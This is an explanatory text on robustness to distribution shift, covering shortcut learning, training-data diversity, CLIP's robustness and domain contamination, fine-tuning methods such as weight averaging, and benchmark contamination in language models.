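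Diverse training data can fail to remove the shortcut if the network can tell the sources apart. The network can then use the background in images that look like the first source and the shape in the others. Its error is (5% + 20%)/2 = 12.5%, lower than the 20% from shape alone, so training pushes the network towards this rule. The pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital could have learned such a rule.

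### When the shortcut never fails in training

In the cow example, the second source made the shortcut less accurate on the training data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) proved that diversity can help even when the shortcut remains 100% accurate in training. The paper studied a small transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, on a copying task. Each sequence consists of ℓ random words, a trigger word, an answer word, another ℓ random words and the trigger again. The model must then produce the answer word.

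Two rules solve this task. One is a positional shortcut. If ℓ is 3, the second trigger is the ninth word and the answer is the fifth, so the model can learn to copy word 5 whenever a sequence ends at word 9. The other is the general rule, which researchers call an induction head, and it is to find the earlier occurrence of the trigger and copy the word after it. The rules give different answers if a test sequence has one random word before the first trigger and five after the answer. The sequence still ends at word 9, but the answer is now the third word, so the shortcut copies a random word.

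Early in training the model picks up both rules, and the stronger one determines its output. It has to learn the shortcut separately for each length, because position 9 points to word 5, position 11 to word 6, and so on. The general rule gains strength from sequences of every length. Kawata and colleagues compare the two with the ratio

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with length ℓ. The division by ℓ reflects the weaker signal from longer sequences, over which an untrained model spreads its attention more thinly. If every sequence has ℓ = 3, R is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, R is 0.27.

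According to the theorem, the model learns the general rule if R is below a certain threshold, and fails on some new sequences if R is above a second, similar threshold. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to the number of different trigger words, because the model has to learn the rule for each one. Adding a million sequences with ℓ = 3 would leave R at 1, so more examples cannot make up for a lack of variety.

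The ratio also depends on which lengths the data include. Lengths from 10 to 15, again six in total, give an R of 0.20. Longer sequences take more computation, so the researchers worked out which mixture needs the least while keeping R at or below 1 divided by the number of triggers. With four triggers, that mixture is 10% length 1, 20% length 2, 30% length 3 and 40% length 4.

The proof covers a single-layer network, one training step for each of its two weight matrices, and inputs that already identify the previous word. In an experiment with a three-layer transformer and standard training, a wider range of lengths also led to the general rule, though the change was less abrupt. Neither result quantifies how much diversity a full-sized language model needs.

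### Augmentation

Developers can create some diversity by altering the examples they have. AugMix, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019, does this for images in three steps:

1. Make three altered copies of a training image, each with one to three random operations such as rotating or shearing.
2. Average the copies with random weights and blend the result with the original image.
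3. Repeat this to get a second blend, and penalise the network if its predictions for the original and the two blends differ.

AugMix reduced the error from 28.4% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and snow, and from 54.3% to 37.8% on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues had excluded operations that resembled the test corruptions, so the network was not trained on them.

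Taori's comparison of 204 ImageNet models showed that robustness to artificial corruptions is weak evidence of robustness to natural shifts. An image operation can tilt a photograph of a cow, but it can't show the cow on a beach or from behind. The developer also has to know which changes leave the label intact, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side.

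### Domain randomisation

A simulator allows larger changes because the developer controls the whole scene. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues used one to train a network to locate simple objects on a table. They gave each simulated scene random textures, lighting, camera positions and distracting objects rather than trying to make the images realistic. They hoped the network would then handle real images as one more variation.

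The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, without training on any real images of the task. A robot arm using it picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts. Variety mattered here too, since accuracy fell markedly when the researchers trained the network with fewer than about 1,000 textures.

Domain randomisation works only if the random scenes include something close to the real conditions, which is the same requirement as in importance weighting. The requirement is easier to meet for colours and lighting than for friction or soft materials. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, randomising physical properties as well as appearances. The real hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts on cubes that needed 15 rotations and in about 20% on the hardest ones. Some of the failures may be due to the difficulty of the task rather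 than to the simulator.

### CLIP and the ImageNet shifts

The internet contains far more variety than a developer could design. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and used them to train the image model CLIP. In training, the network receives an image and has to pick out its text from 32,768 candidates, according to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*. To classify new images, a user describes each class in words, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model selects the description that fits best. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

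OpenAI compared a large CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2% of the ordinary ImageNet test images correctly, but their results on other test sets were very different.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds, angles and positions) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
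| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen for difficulty) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because ImageNet-A includes only photographs that a similar network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. The other rows show a large gain in effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what a model's ImageNet score predicts. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%, though most of the gain disappeared when the researchers fitted a classifier to ImageNet.

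These results may mean that CLIP learned general features from varied images, and that these features transferred to unseen domains. Alternatively, sketches and paintings may have been new to the ResNet but not to CLIP, because CLIP was trained on images from the internet, which include many of both.

Radford and colleagues checked the training data for copies of test images, a narrower problem. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%. Removing the overlapping images rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest detected gain from overlap was 0.6 points. Their detector may have missed some copies, but overlap on this scale cannot explain a 51-point lead on ImageNet-R.

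The same researchers also found support for the second reading. CLIP classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. Yet it did well on digitally rendered text, which is common in its training data. The researchers searched those data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. CLIP also performed close to chance at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph, another task that its training data probably did not include.

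### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies that trained models on random subsets | Accuracy changed, but effective robustness did not |
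| Captions as training labels | CLIP and an ordinary classifier trained on the same images | No gain from captions |
| Wording of the class descriptions | More than 100 variations | No real gain |
| Contrastive loss, which rewards matching pairs | Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or no gain |
| Distribution of the training images | Flickr photographs in place of ImageNet | A clear gain |

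To test whether training on captions makes models more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model to match images with this text and another to predict the usual class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the first model with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

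They then tried the reverse, keeping a diverse set of images while removing most of the language. They first trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions mentioned exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same images with full captions. The two had similar effective robustness.

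Fang and colleagues concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped indirectly by making it possible to train on millions of varied images that nobody had sorted into classes. Captions may have other benefits. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that more descriptive text made CLIP less biased towards common classes, but this is a different property from robustness to a new domain.

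The experiments support the claim about the distribution better than the claim about diversity. Fang and colleagues showed that the choice of images matters, but they did not identify which property of the images was responsible. Flickr and ImageNet images differ in subject, style, quality and much else, and the experiments did not vary diversity alone.

### More sources, diluted robustness

If diversity itself were the cause, a mixture of several web sources should do better than any one of them. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six sources of 5 to 15 million captioned images each: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, Shutterstock (stock photos), and two collections from the wider web, LAION and Conceptual Captions. They trained CLIP models on each source and measured the models' effective robustness.

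No source was best on every distribution shift. Shutterstock led on sketches and Reddit on ObjectNet, while all six sources gave the same results on ImageNet-V2. Mixing Flickr and LAION images gave an effective robustness between those of models trained on either source alone, rather than combining the sources' strengths. This held both for 7.5 million images from each source and for all 30 million images, and changing the proportions moved the result smoothly from one source's level to the other's. A mixture of three sources was also less robust than the best of the three alone.

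A simplified version of their theory shows why. Suppose that one source gives a classifier a signal of strength 1 for photographs and 0.4 for sketches, and a second source gives 1 and 0.8. If the two test sets are equally noisy, the ratio of sketch signal to photograph signal is the slope of the line relating sketch accuracy to photograph accuracy on the bell-curve scale. Training on equal parts of both sources averages the signals to 1 and 0.6, so the slope is 0.6, between the separate sources' slopes of 0.4 and 0.8. A model that classifies 84.1% of photographs correctly would then classify 65.5% of sketches correctly if trained on the first source, 78.8% if trained on the second and 72.6% if trained on the mixture. More data from the same mixture can raise both accuracies, but the model stays on the same line.

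The finding is a reason not to add sources at random, but a mixture can still be the safer choice. Suppose one source adds 10 points of effective robustness on sketches and none on unusual viewpoints, while a second does the opposite. An equal mixture might add about 5 points on each. A developer who expects sketches does better with the first source, but one who doesn't know which shift to expect can use the mixture to avoid the worst case of no gain. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately on several shifts and then taking more data from the better ones. Training a separate model on each source and averaging their outputs predicts well how a model trained on the mixture will perform, without training one on all the data.

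The simplified theory also partly explains why filtering works. LAION excludes web images whose captions matched them poorly according to an existing CLIP model. In the theory, filtering always makes the trained model more robust if the filtering model is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data.

### Removing the drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether CLIP's training data already included the supposedly unseen domains. Some of the same researchers had earlier removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well when trained on the rest. But at least 6.4% of the 187 million remaining images were drawings, paintings or other renditions. These differed from the test images but shared their style. The researchers call this overlap in style domain contamination,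 as distinct from the presence of particular test images in the training data.

To remove the whole domain, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these to train classifiers to sort a set of about 200 million. They set a strict threshold, at which 98% of accepted images belonged to the right class. This gave them 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because some collections of paintings and drawings also contained photographs.

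They then trained CLIP from scratch on several datasets of 57 million images. The table gives the average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

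Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The strict filter had also removed many ambiguous images, which could have contributed to the drop. This is unlikely, because adding only clear renditions restored the lost accuracy (second and third rows). Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered it on photographs by less than one point.

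The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. Across these sizes, the model trained only on photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on random web images on most rendition test sets. They therefore expect the result to hold for larger datasets, though they did not train on hundreds of millions of photographs. They also did not check whether the photographs and renditions showed the same kinds of object, so some of the difference may come from subject matter rather than style.

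For the best overall accuracy, the paper's main text recommends anywhere from one rendition for every three photographs to equal numbers of each. A figure caption instead gives a range from equal numbers to three renditions per photograph, so equal numbers fall within both ranges.

### General features or familiar domains

These experiments indicate that most of CLIP's advantage on drawings and paintings came from having trained on such images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the model trained only on photographs had effective robustness on renditions much closer to that of ordinary ImageNet models.

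Photographs still taught the models some features that were useful for drawings, although a small number of drawings taught those features much more efficiently. The model trained without renditions reached 17.8% accuracy on test sets with between 200 and about 1,000 classes, where guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

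The explanation is less clear for unusual photographs. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as one trained on the full range of web images, so its advantage over ImageNet models cannot have come from drawings. The model may have learned general features, or its training photographs may have included the odd angles and backgrounds found in these test sets. Testing this would require removing such photographs from the training data, as the researchers did with renditions, but images are harder to sort by angle than by style.

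Two other comparisons suggest that CLIP's robustness depends on what a model's training data shares with the test. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that models trained with ImageNet labels were more accurate than CLIP models on most of the robustness test sets. The exceptions were ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two made up mainly of renditions. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes a study that measured robustness relative to both ImageNet and a set of 15 million Flickr images. Relative to the Flickr images, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others.

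If a developer's conditions are well represented on the web, it may not matter whether the model generalises or has already trained on similar images, since it works either way. The difference matters for conditions that are rare or absent there, such as images from a new medical scanner. A high score on sketches is poor evidence that the model will work on those images, because it has probably trained on millions of sketches.

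### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robot developers cannot easily download training data, because a person usually has to demonstrate each task. They must decide whether to record more demonstrations in the same room or move to another. In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues studied this choice using more than 40,000 human demonstrations and over 15,000 trials on real robots, in tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse.

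Performance in new rooms with new objects rose roughly as a power law with the number of training environments and objects, meaning that each doubling closed about the same proportion of the remaining gap. The number of demonstrations per environment mattered much less, and beyond a certain point adding more hardly helped. For tasks of this difficulty, Lin and colleagues recommend about 50 demonstrations in each of many environments, with a different object in each. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon to achieve success rates of about 90% on two tasks in unfamiliar places.

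A rough calculation shows why extra demonstrations stop helping. Suppose that each room pulls what the robot learns away from the general pattern with a variance of 1, and that each demonstration adds its own variation with a variance of 10. With E rooms and D demonstrations in each, the variance of the average is

1/E + 10/(E × D).

For 1,600 demonstrations, this is 0.131 with 8 rooms and 200 demonstrations in each, but 0.038 with 32 rooms and 50 in each. Recording ten times as many demonstrations in the same 32 rooms, or 500 in each, would lower it only to 0.032. Robots do not learn by simple averaging, but differences between rooms limit them in a similar way.

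In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 on longer household tasks. Its robots, which have arms on a wheeled base, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that had supplied no training data. The company trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes and other locations. The version trained on about 100 locations performed almost as well in new homes as a version that had also trained on data from those homes.

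In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than those locations, including other kinds of robot and images and text from the web. Removing the data from other robots made the model clearly worse, so the result does not mean that 100 homes would be enough on their own. The company also ran the tests itself, in a small number of homes, and the robots still made mistakes. As with the four hospitals discussed earlier, success in a few homes leaves wide uncertainty about the next one, however many times the robot repeats a task in each.

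## Fine-tuning without losing robustness, 2021–2026

CLIP did well on sketches and paintings when OpenAI used it without further training, but most developers want to adapt such a model to their own data, and this can undo part of the advantage. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average on the five shifted test sets of the previous section fell from 73.4% to 68.6%, a loss that a developer who looked only at the ImageNet score would have missed. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but fell by 12.3 points on ImageNet-A.

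### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain one way fine-tuning can reduce robustness. Fine-tuning usually starts with a new last layer that has random weights. The first training steps correct this layer but also change the layers below it. Those changes depend on the fine-tuning inputs, so the features change much more for similar inputs than for others. The last layer then adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

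A network with three weights can show the effect. It computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ produce the feature and v is the last layer. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already found b₁ = b₂ = 1, so only v = 1 remains to be learned. Every fine-tuning image shows daylight, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Night images have x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the correct output is 1 for both.

If the developer trains only v, v reaches 1 and the network is correct by day and by night. If the developer trains all three weights starting from v = 0, v and b₁ rise together, while b₂ stays at 1 because its gradient is proportional to x₂. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, and training ends when v × b₁ = 1, at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The network is then correct by day but outputs 0.79 instead of 1 at night. Stopping at a different point would not make both outputs correct,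 because the night output is correct only when v = 1, where the day output would be 1.41.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks with squared error. If the pretrained features are good enough and the new domain contains inputs unlike any in the training data, the out-of-distribution error of a model fine-tuned from a randomly initialised last layer stays above a fixed positive bound throughout training.

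They then tested real networks on ten distribution shifts. The ID averages in the table cover the six datasets used for fine-tuning.

| What the developer trains | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Only the last layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The last layer first, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the whole network gave accuracy about 2 points higher in distribution than training only the last layer, but 7 points lower out of distribution. Most of this loss came from three of the ten test sets. The difference was about 18 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and 24 points on DomainNet, where networks trained on sketches had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings. It averaged only 1.2 points on the other seven.

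The theory predicts some of this variation, because it applies only when the shift is large and the pretrained features are good. Training the whole network was better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which imitate the original test sets. It was also better on a set of animal photographs when the pretrained network was weaker (71% against 66% out of distribution).

Even when the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate using OOD test data, which a developer would not have, training the whole network reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the last layer alone. Training for too long therefore does not fully explain the problem. Fine-tuning moved the features of the animal photographs by an average distance of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The ID features moved further, as predicted, but the difference was small, so the effect in the real photographs is less clear-cut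 than in the three-weight example.

### Training the last layer first

Kumar and colleagues recommend the remedy in the third row of the table. The developer first trains the new last layer with everything else frozen, and then fine-tunes the whole network from there. In the example, the first stage finds v = 1, which brings the error to zero, so the second stage changes nothing. Real features are imperfect, so the second stage still has something to improve, but it makes smaller changes because it starts from a sensible last layer. On the animal photographs, the two-stage method moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. It takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, because the first stage adds little.

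It does not always match ordinary fine-tuning in distribution. On satellite images of North America it reached 51.8%, against 56.5%.

Starting with a good last layer does not prevent all the damage. CLIP can build a last layer from written descriptions of the classes. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from this layer, and their model still lost 4.8 points on the shifted test sets.

### Averaging the weights

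Wortsman and colleagues therefore repair the model after fine-tuning, with a method called WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). They take a weighted average of every weight in the network before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) θ_pretrained + α θ_fine-tuned.

Setting α = 0 gives the pretrained model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network of the same size, so it takes no extra compute to run. The table shows the large CLIP model with α = 0.5.

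| Test set | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

The averaged model was more accurate than both of the models it combined on all six test sets. Across the five shifted sets it scored 76.9%, 8.3 points above the fine-tuned model. On six further shifts, including new wildlife cameras and satellite images from other regions, averaging raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by between 1.7 and 23.2 points and lowered its accuracy on the original data by at most 0.3 points.

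### Why an average of two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two networks normally produces one that works badly. In the three-weight network, b₁ = v = 1 and b₁ = v = −1 give the same answer for every day image, because the answer depends only on the product b₁v. Averaging the two gives b₁ = v = 0, and the network then always outputs 0. Large networks have the same problem, and when two of them started from different random weights, their average does no better than guessing.

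Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice and found that the error stayed low all along the straight line between the two resulting sets of weights. In the small example, the weights b₁ = v = 1 and the fine-tuned weights 1.27 and 0.79 both give an output of 1 by day. Their average gives 1.01 by day and 0.89 at night, so it recovers half of what fine-tuning lost at night and loses almost nothing by day. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar low-error path between CLIP and its fine-tuned version, but they leave open why the path exists in large networks.

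There is a partial explanation for why averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models can produce a model that beats both. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class, so when the models disagree, the average usually gives the more confident one's answer. Suppose the pretrained model scores a sketch 6 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", while the fine-tuned model gives 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the answer is "lemon". The pretrained model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow each model where it was more accurate.

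The method needs a pretrained model that can already perform the task. For models without a classifier, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages two networks, one in which only the last layer was trained and one in which the last layer was trained before the rest.

### Low-rank updates

A developer can also limit the changes during fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, for a small rank r. With a rank of 8, the correction to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) calls LoRA the most widely adopted method of its kind.

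According to *Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models via Aligned Model Merging* (2025), Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA preserves more of the original model's knowledge than full fine-tuning does. *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP at ranks from 4 to 256 and found that robustness tended to fall as the rank rose. But a low rank does not guarantee robustness, because it restricts the form of the weight update and not its size.

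### Tests on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and the averaging method has remained effective for CLIP. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) combined it with a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original, which raised both ID and OOD accuracy across several CLIP models. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining averaging with a penalty on complexity. Because each paper promotes its own new penalty, they are better evidence that averaging is still useful than that either penalty is the best available.

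The results were very different for models that answer questions about pictures. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter Google model, on about 444,000 questions and tested it on nine other datasets. They used LoRA throughout.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3% | 62.6% |
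| Only the last layer | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| Last layer first | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Weight averaging, α = 0.5 | 71.4% | 53.5% |
| SPD | 87.4% | 63.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised PaliGemma's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by 25 points, so it had lost no robustness to restore, and both remedies made the model worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the results differ from CLIP's because the two kinds of model are fine-tuned differently. Turning CLIP into a classifier involves discarding its text encoder and training the rest of the model with a new objective, while PaliGemma keeps its structure and still produces text, as it did in pretraining.

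The averaged model did not collapse. It scored 53.5%, slightly above 49.9%, the midpoint between the original and fine-tuned models' scores. But a score near the midpoint is a poor result when one of the two models is far better on all the data, whereas with CLIP each model was better on some of it.

Several of the nine test sets are also close to the training data. On one of them, which removes irrelevant objects from the pictures, the fine-tuned model scored 94.4%, more than on the original questions. On the three most distant sets, ordinary fine-tuning still raised the average from 20.1% to 37.8%. A method called FTP, which limits how far each layer's weights can move from their pretrained values, averaged 42.0% on those three sets but scored 4.5 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning in distribution. SPD applies such a limit only to selected layers and beat ordinary fine-tuning by about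 one point. Some of the same researchers developed both methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The evidence for language models is mixed. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, with those of the versions they were trained from. For two of the models, even a small share of the earlier weights lowered performance, in one case severely. The third improved slightly. The researchers suspect that training had moved the weights too far from the earlier versions for the path between them to keep the low error that averaging relies on. They also compared almost 30 models before and after further training and found little to moderate forgetting in most, so there was often not much lost performance for averaging to restore.

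*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) had more success. Averaging a 2-billion-parameter model with an earlier version of itself made it more likely to solve a mathematics problem at least once in several attempts. Neither study measured accuracy in a new domain. Harmon and colleagues tested retained knowledge by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before the training but incorrectly afterwards.

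### Choosing α and the stopping point

Developers have to choose the settings for all these methods without data from the unseen domain, and in-distribution (ID) validation is a poor guide. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two different learning rates, the results differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted test sets. Choosing how long to train poses the same problem. According to *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a CLIP model that trains for longer fits its fine-tuning data better but gradually loses accuracy on shifted data, so a developer who watches only the ID score will stop too late.

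The mismatch between validation and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is sometimes minor. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes six searches for the best setting of a model that outlines structures in medical images. In five of them, the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one OOD test set, but the paper calls the effect small.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new domain. On their shifted test sets, this default scored only half a point below the best value chosen in hindsight. With PaliGemma, however, it scored 9 points lower than no averaging, so it is not safe for every kind of model.

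Some developers choose α on the test data. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which presents a model for searching fashion photographs, tried ten values on its evaluation benchmarks and kept the best. The paper calls this standard practice and argues that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. But because the choice used labels from the test domains, the scores don't show how well the method would work in a domain without labels.

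A developer with data from several domains can instead choose α on a held-out domain, as in the DomainBed comparison. Trying eleven values of α takes only one fine-tuning run, because each value needs just a new average and test. Koh and colleagues found that, on several WILDS datasets, choosing the stopping point and other settings on held-out domains gave OOD results similar to or slightly better than choosing them on ID data.

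Other methods use unlabelled data from the new domain. *Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, 2025) chooses between saved versions of a model by comparing their internal activations on source data with those on a few unlabelled target examples. DaWin, which *TRACER* (2026) lists among the successors of WiSE-FT, sets α separately for each input according to how uncertain the predictions are. DaWin could fail where a shortcut makes a model confidently wrong, as with the blond men in CelebA.

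### Diverse data for pretraining or for fine-tuning

The choice of data can also protect robustness, and a developer with a limited budget has to decide at which stage to add variety. *Opportunities of Self Supervised Learning for GNSS* (Barbero and Ekambi, 2026) compares the two stages in satellite positioning. In cities, signals bounce off buildings and reach the receiver late, which shifts the calculated position. The paper uses a network that predicts a correction for each signal. Labelled data require an expensive reference receiver, but any ordinary receiver can record unlabelled data.

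They pretrained the network by hiding the low satellites in a quarter of the sky and having it predict the hidden satellites' features from the other signals. They then froze the pretrained part and trained the rest on labelled data. The basic training data came from highways and lightly built-up streets in Toulouse. Dense, tree-lined streets in the same city represented a slight shift from this data, and Tokyo and Hong Kong a heavy one. The "mixed" training data added recordings from these harder places. The table gives the average of the median error and the 95th-percentile error, in metres.

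| Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Same conditions | Slight shift | Heavy shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | 2.55 | 9.00 | 20.06 |
| Mixed | Basic | 2.55 | 8.59 | 19.70 |
| Basic | Mixed | 2.57 | 9.16 | 18.67 |
| Mixed | Mixed | 2.68 | 8.82 | 18.71 |

Diverse pretraining data reduced the error most under the slight shift, by about 5%, while diverse fine-tuning data reduced it most under the heavy shift, by about 7%. Barbero and Ekambi's explanation is that varied pretraining produces features that cover more conditions, but the later layers need labelled examples of strong reflections to turn those features into large corrections.

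The evidence is narrow. The researchers work for a positioning company and trained a small network of about 500,000 parameters three times per combination, without reporting margins of error. Each of the two gains appears in both relevant comparisons, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But mixed fine-tuning included labelled drives from the harder groups, so those groups were no longer unseen domains, and drives used only in pretraining stayed in the test set. Freezing the pretrained part also meant the labelled data could not improve the features, so full fine-tuning might have given a different result.

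## Language models and agents on new tasks, 2022–2026

The developer of a large language model often cannot tell whether a task is new to the model, whereas a positioning company knows which streets its receivers have recorded and so can tell whether Tokyo is new to its network. The language model's training text includes much of the public web, where people post exam questions, puzzle solutions and corrected computer code, sometimes in many copies. These models also perform tasks from written instructions alone, so most tasks have no separate training set from which a tester could hold out data.

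### Copied items, familiar problems and new tasks

"Unseen" can mean several things for a language model. If a maths question appeared word for word in the training data, a correct answer may show only that the model has memorised it. If the question is new but resembles thousands of others, with different names and numbers, a correct answer shows that the model has learned a method. If the task resembles nothing in the training data, such as a game whose rules nobody has written down, success shows that the model can work out a method for itself.

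Copied questions are the easiest of these to reason about. Suppose that a share c of the test items was in the training data, that the model gets all of those right, and that its accuracy on the others is a. Its score is then

c + (1 − c)a,

which exceeds its true accuracy by c(1 − a). If 10% of the items are copies, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 64%, while one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 95.5%. Contamination therefore inflates a score most when the questions are hard for the model.

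Nobody can say exactly how different a problem must be from the training data to count as a new task. The CLIP experiments on drawings had the same difficulty, because removing copies of the test images still left millions of other drawings in the training data. Testers of language models have mostly looked for copies of test problems, which are easier to detect than similar ones.

### Rewritten tests, later questions and private sets

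One check is to write a new test that matches the old one. GSM8K, a widely used collection of primary-school word problems, had been on the web since 2021. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text (rank correlation about 0.6), so memorisation probably explains part of it.

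The best models scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, which is good evidence that they had learned the method. It is weaker evidence that they had not memorised GSM8K, because by the formula above, a model that solves 95% of new problems would gain only 2.5 points from memorising half of GSM8K.

For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Part of the drop could be due to chance or to harder arithmetic. If a model is right 85% of the time, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 3.6 points by chance alone, and about a third of scores would fall further than that from 85%.

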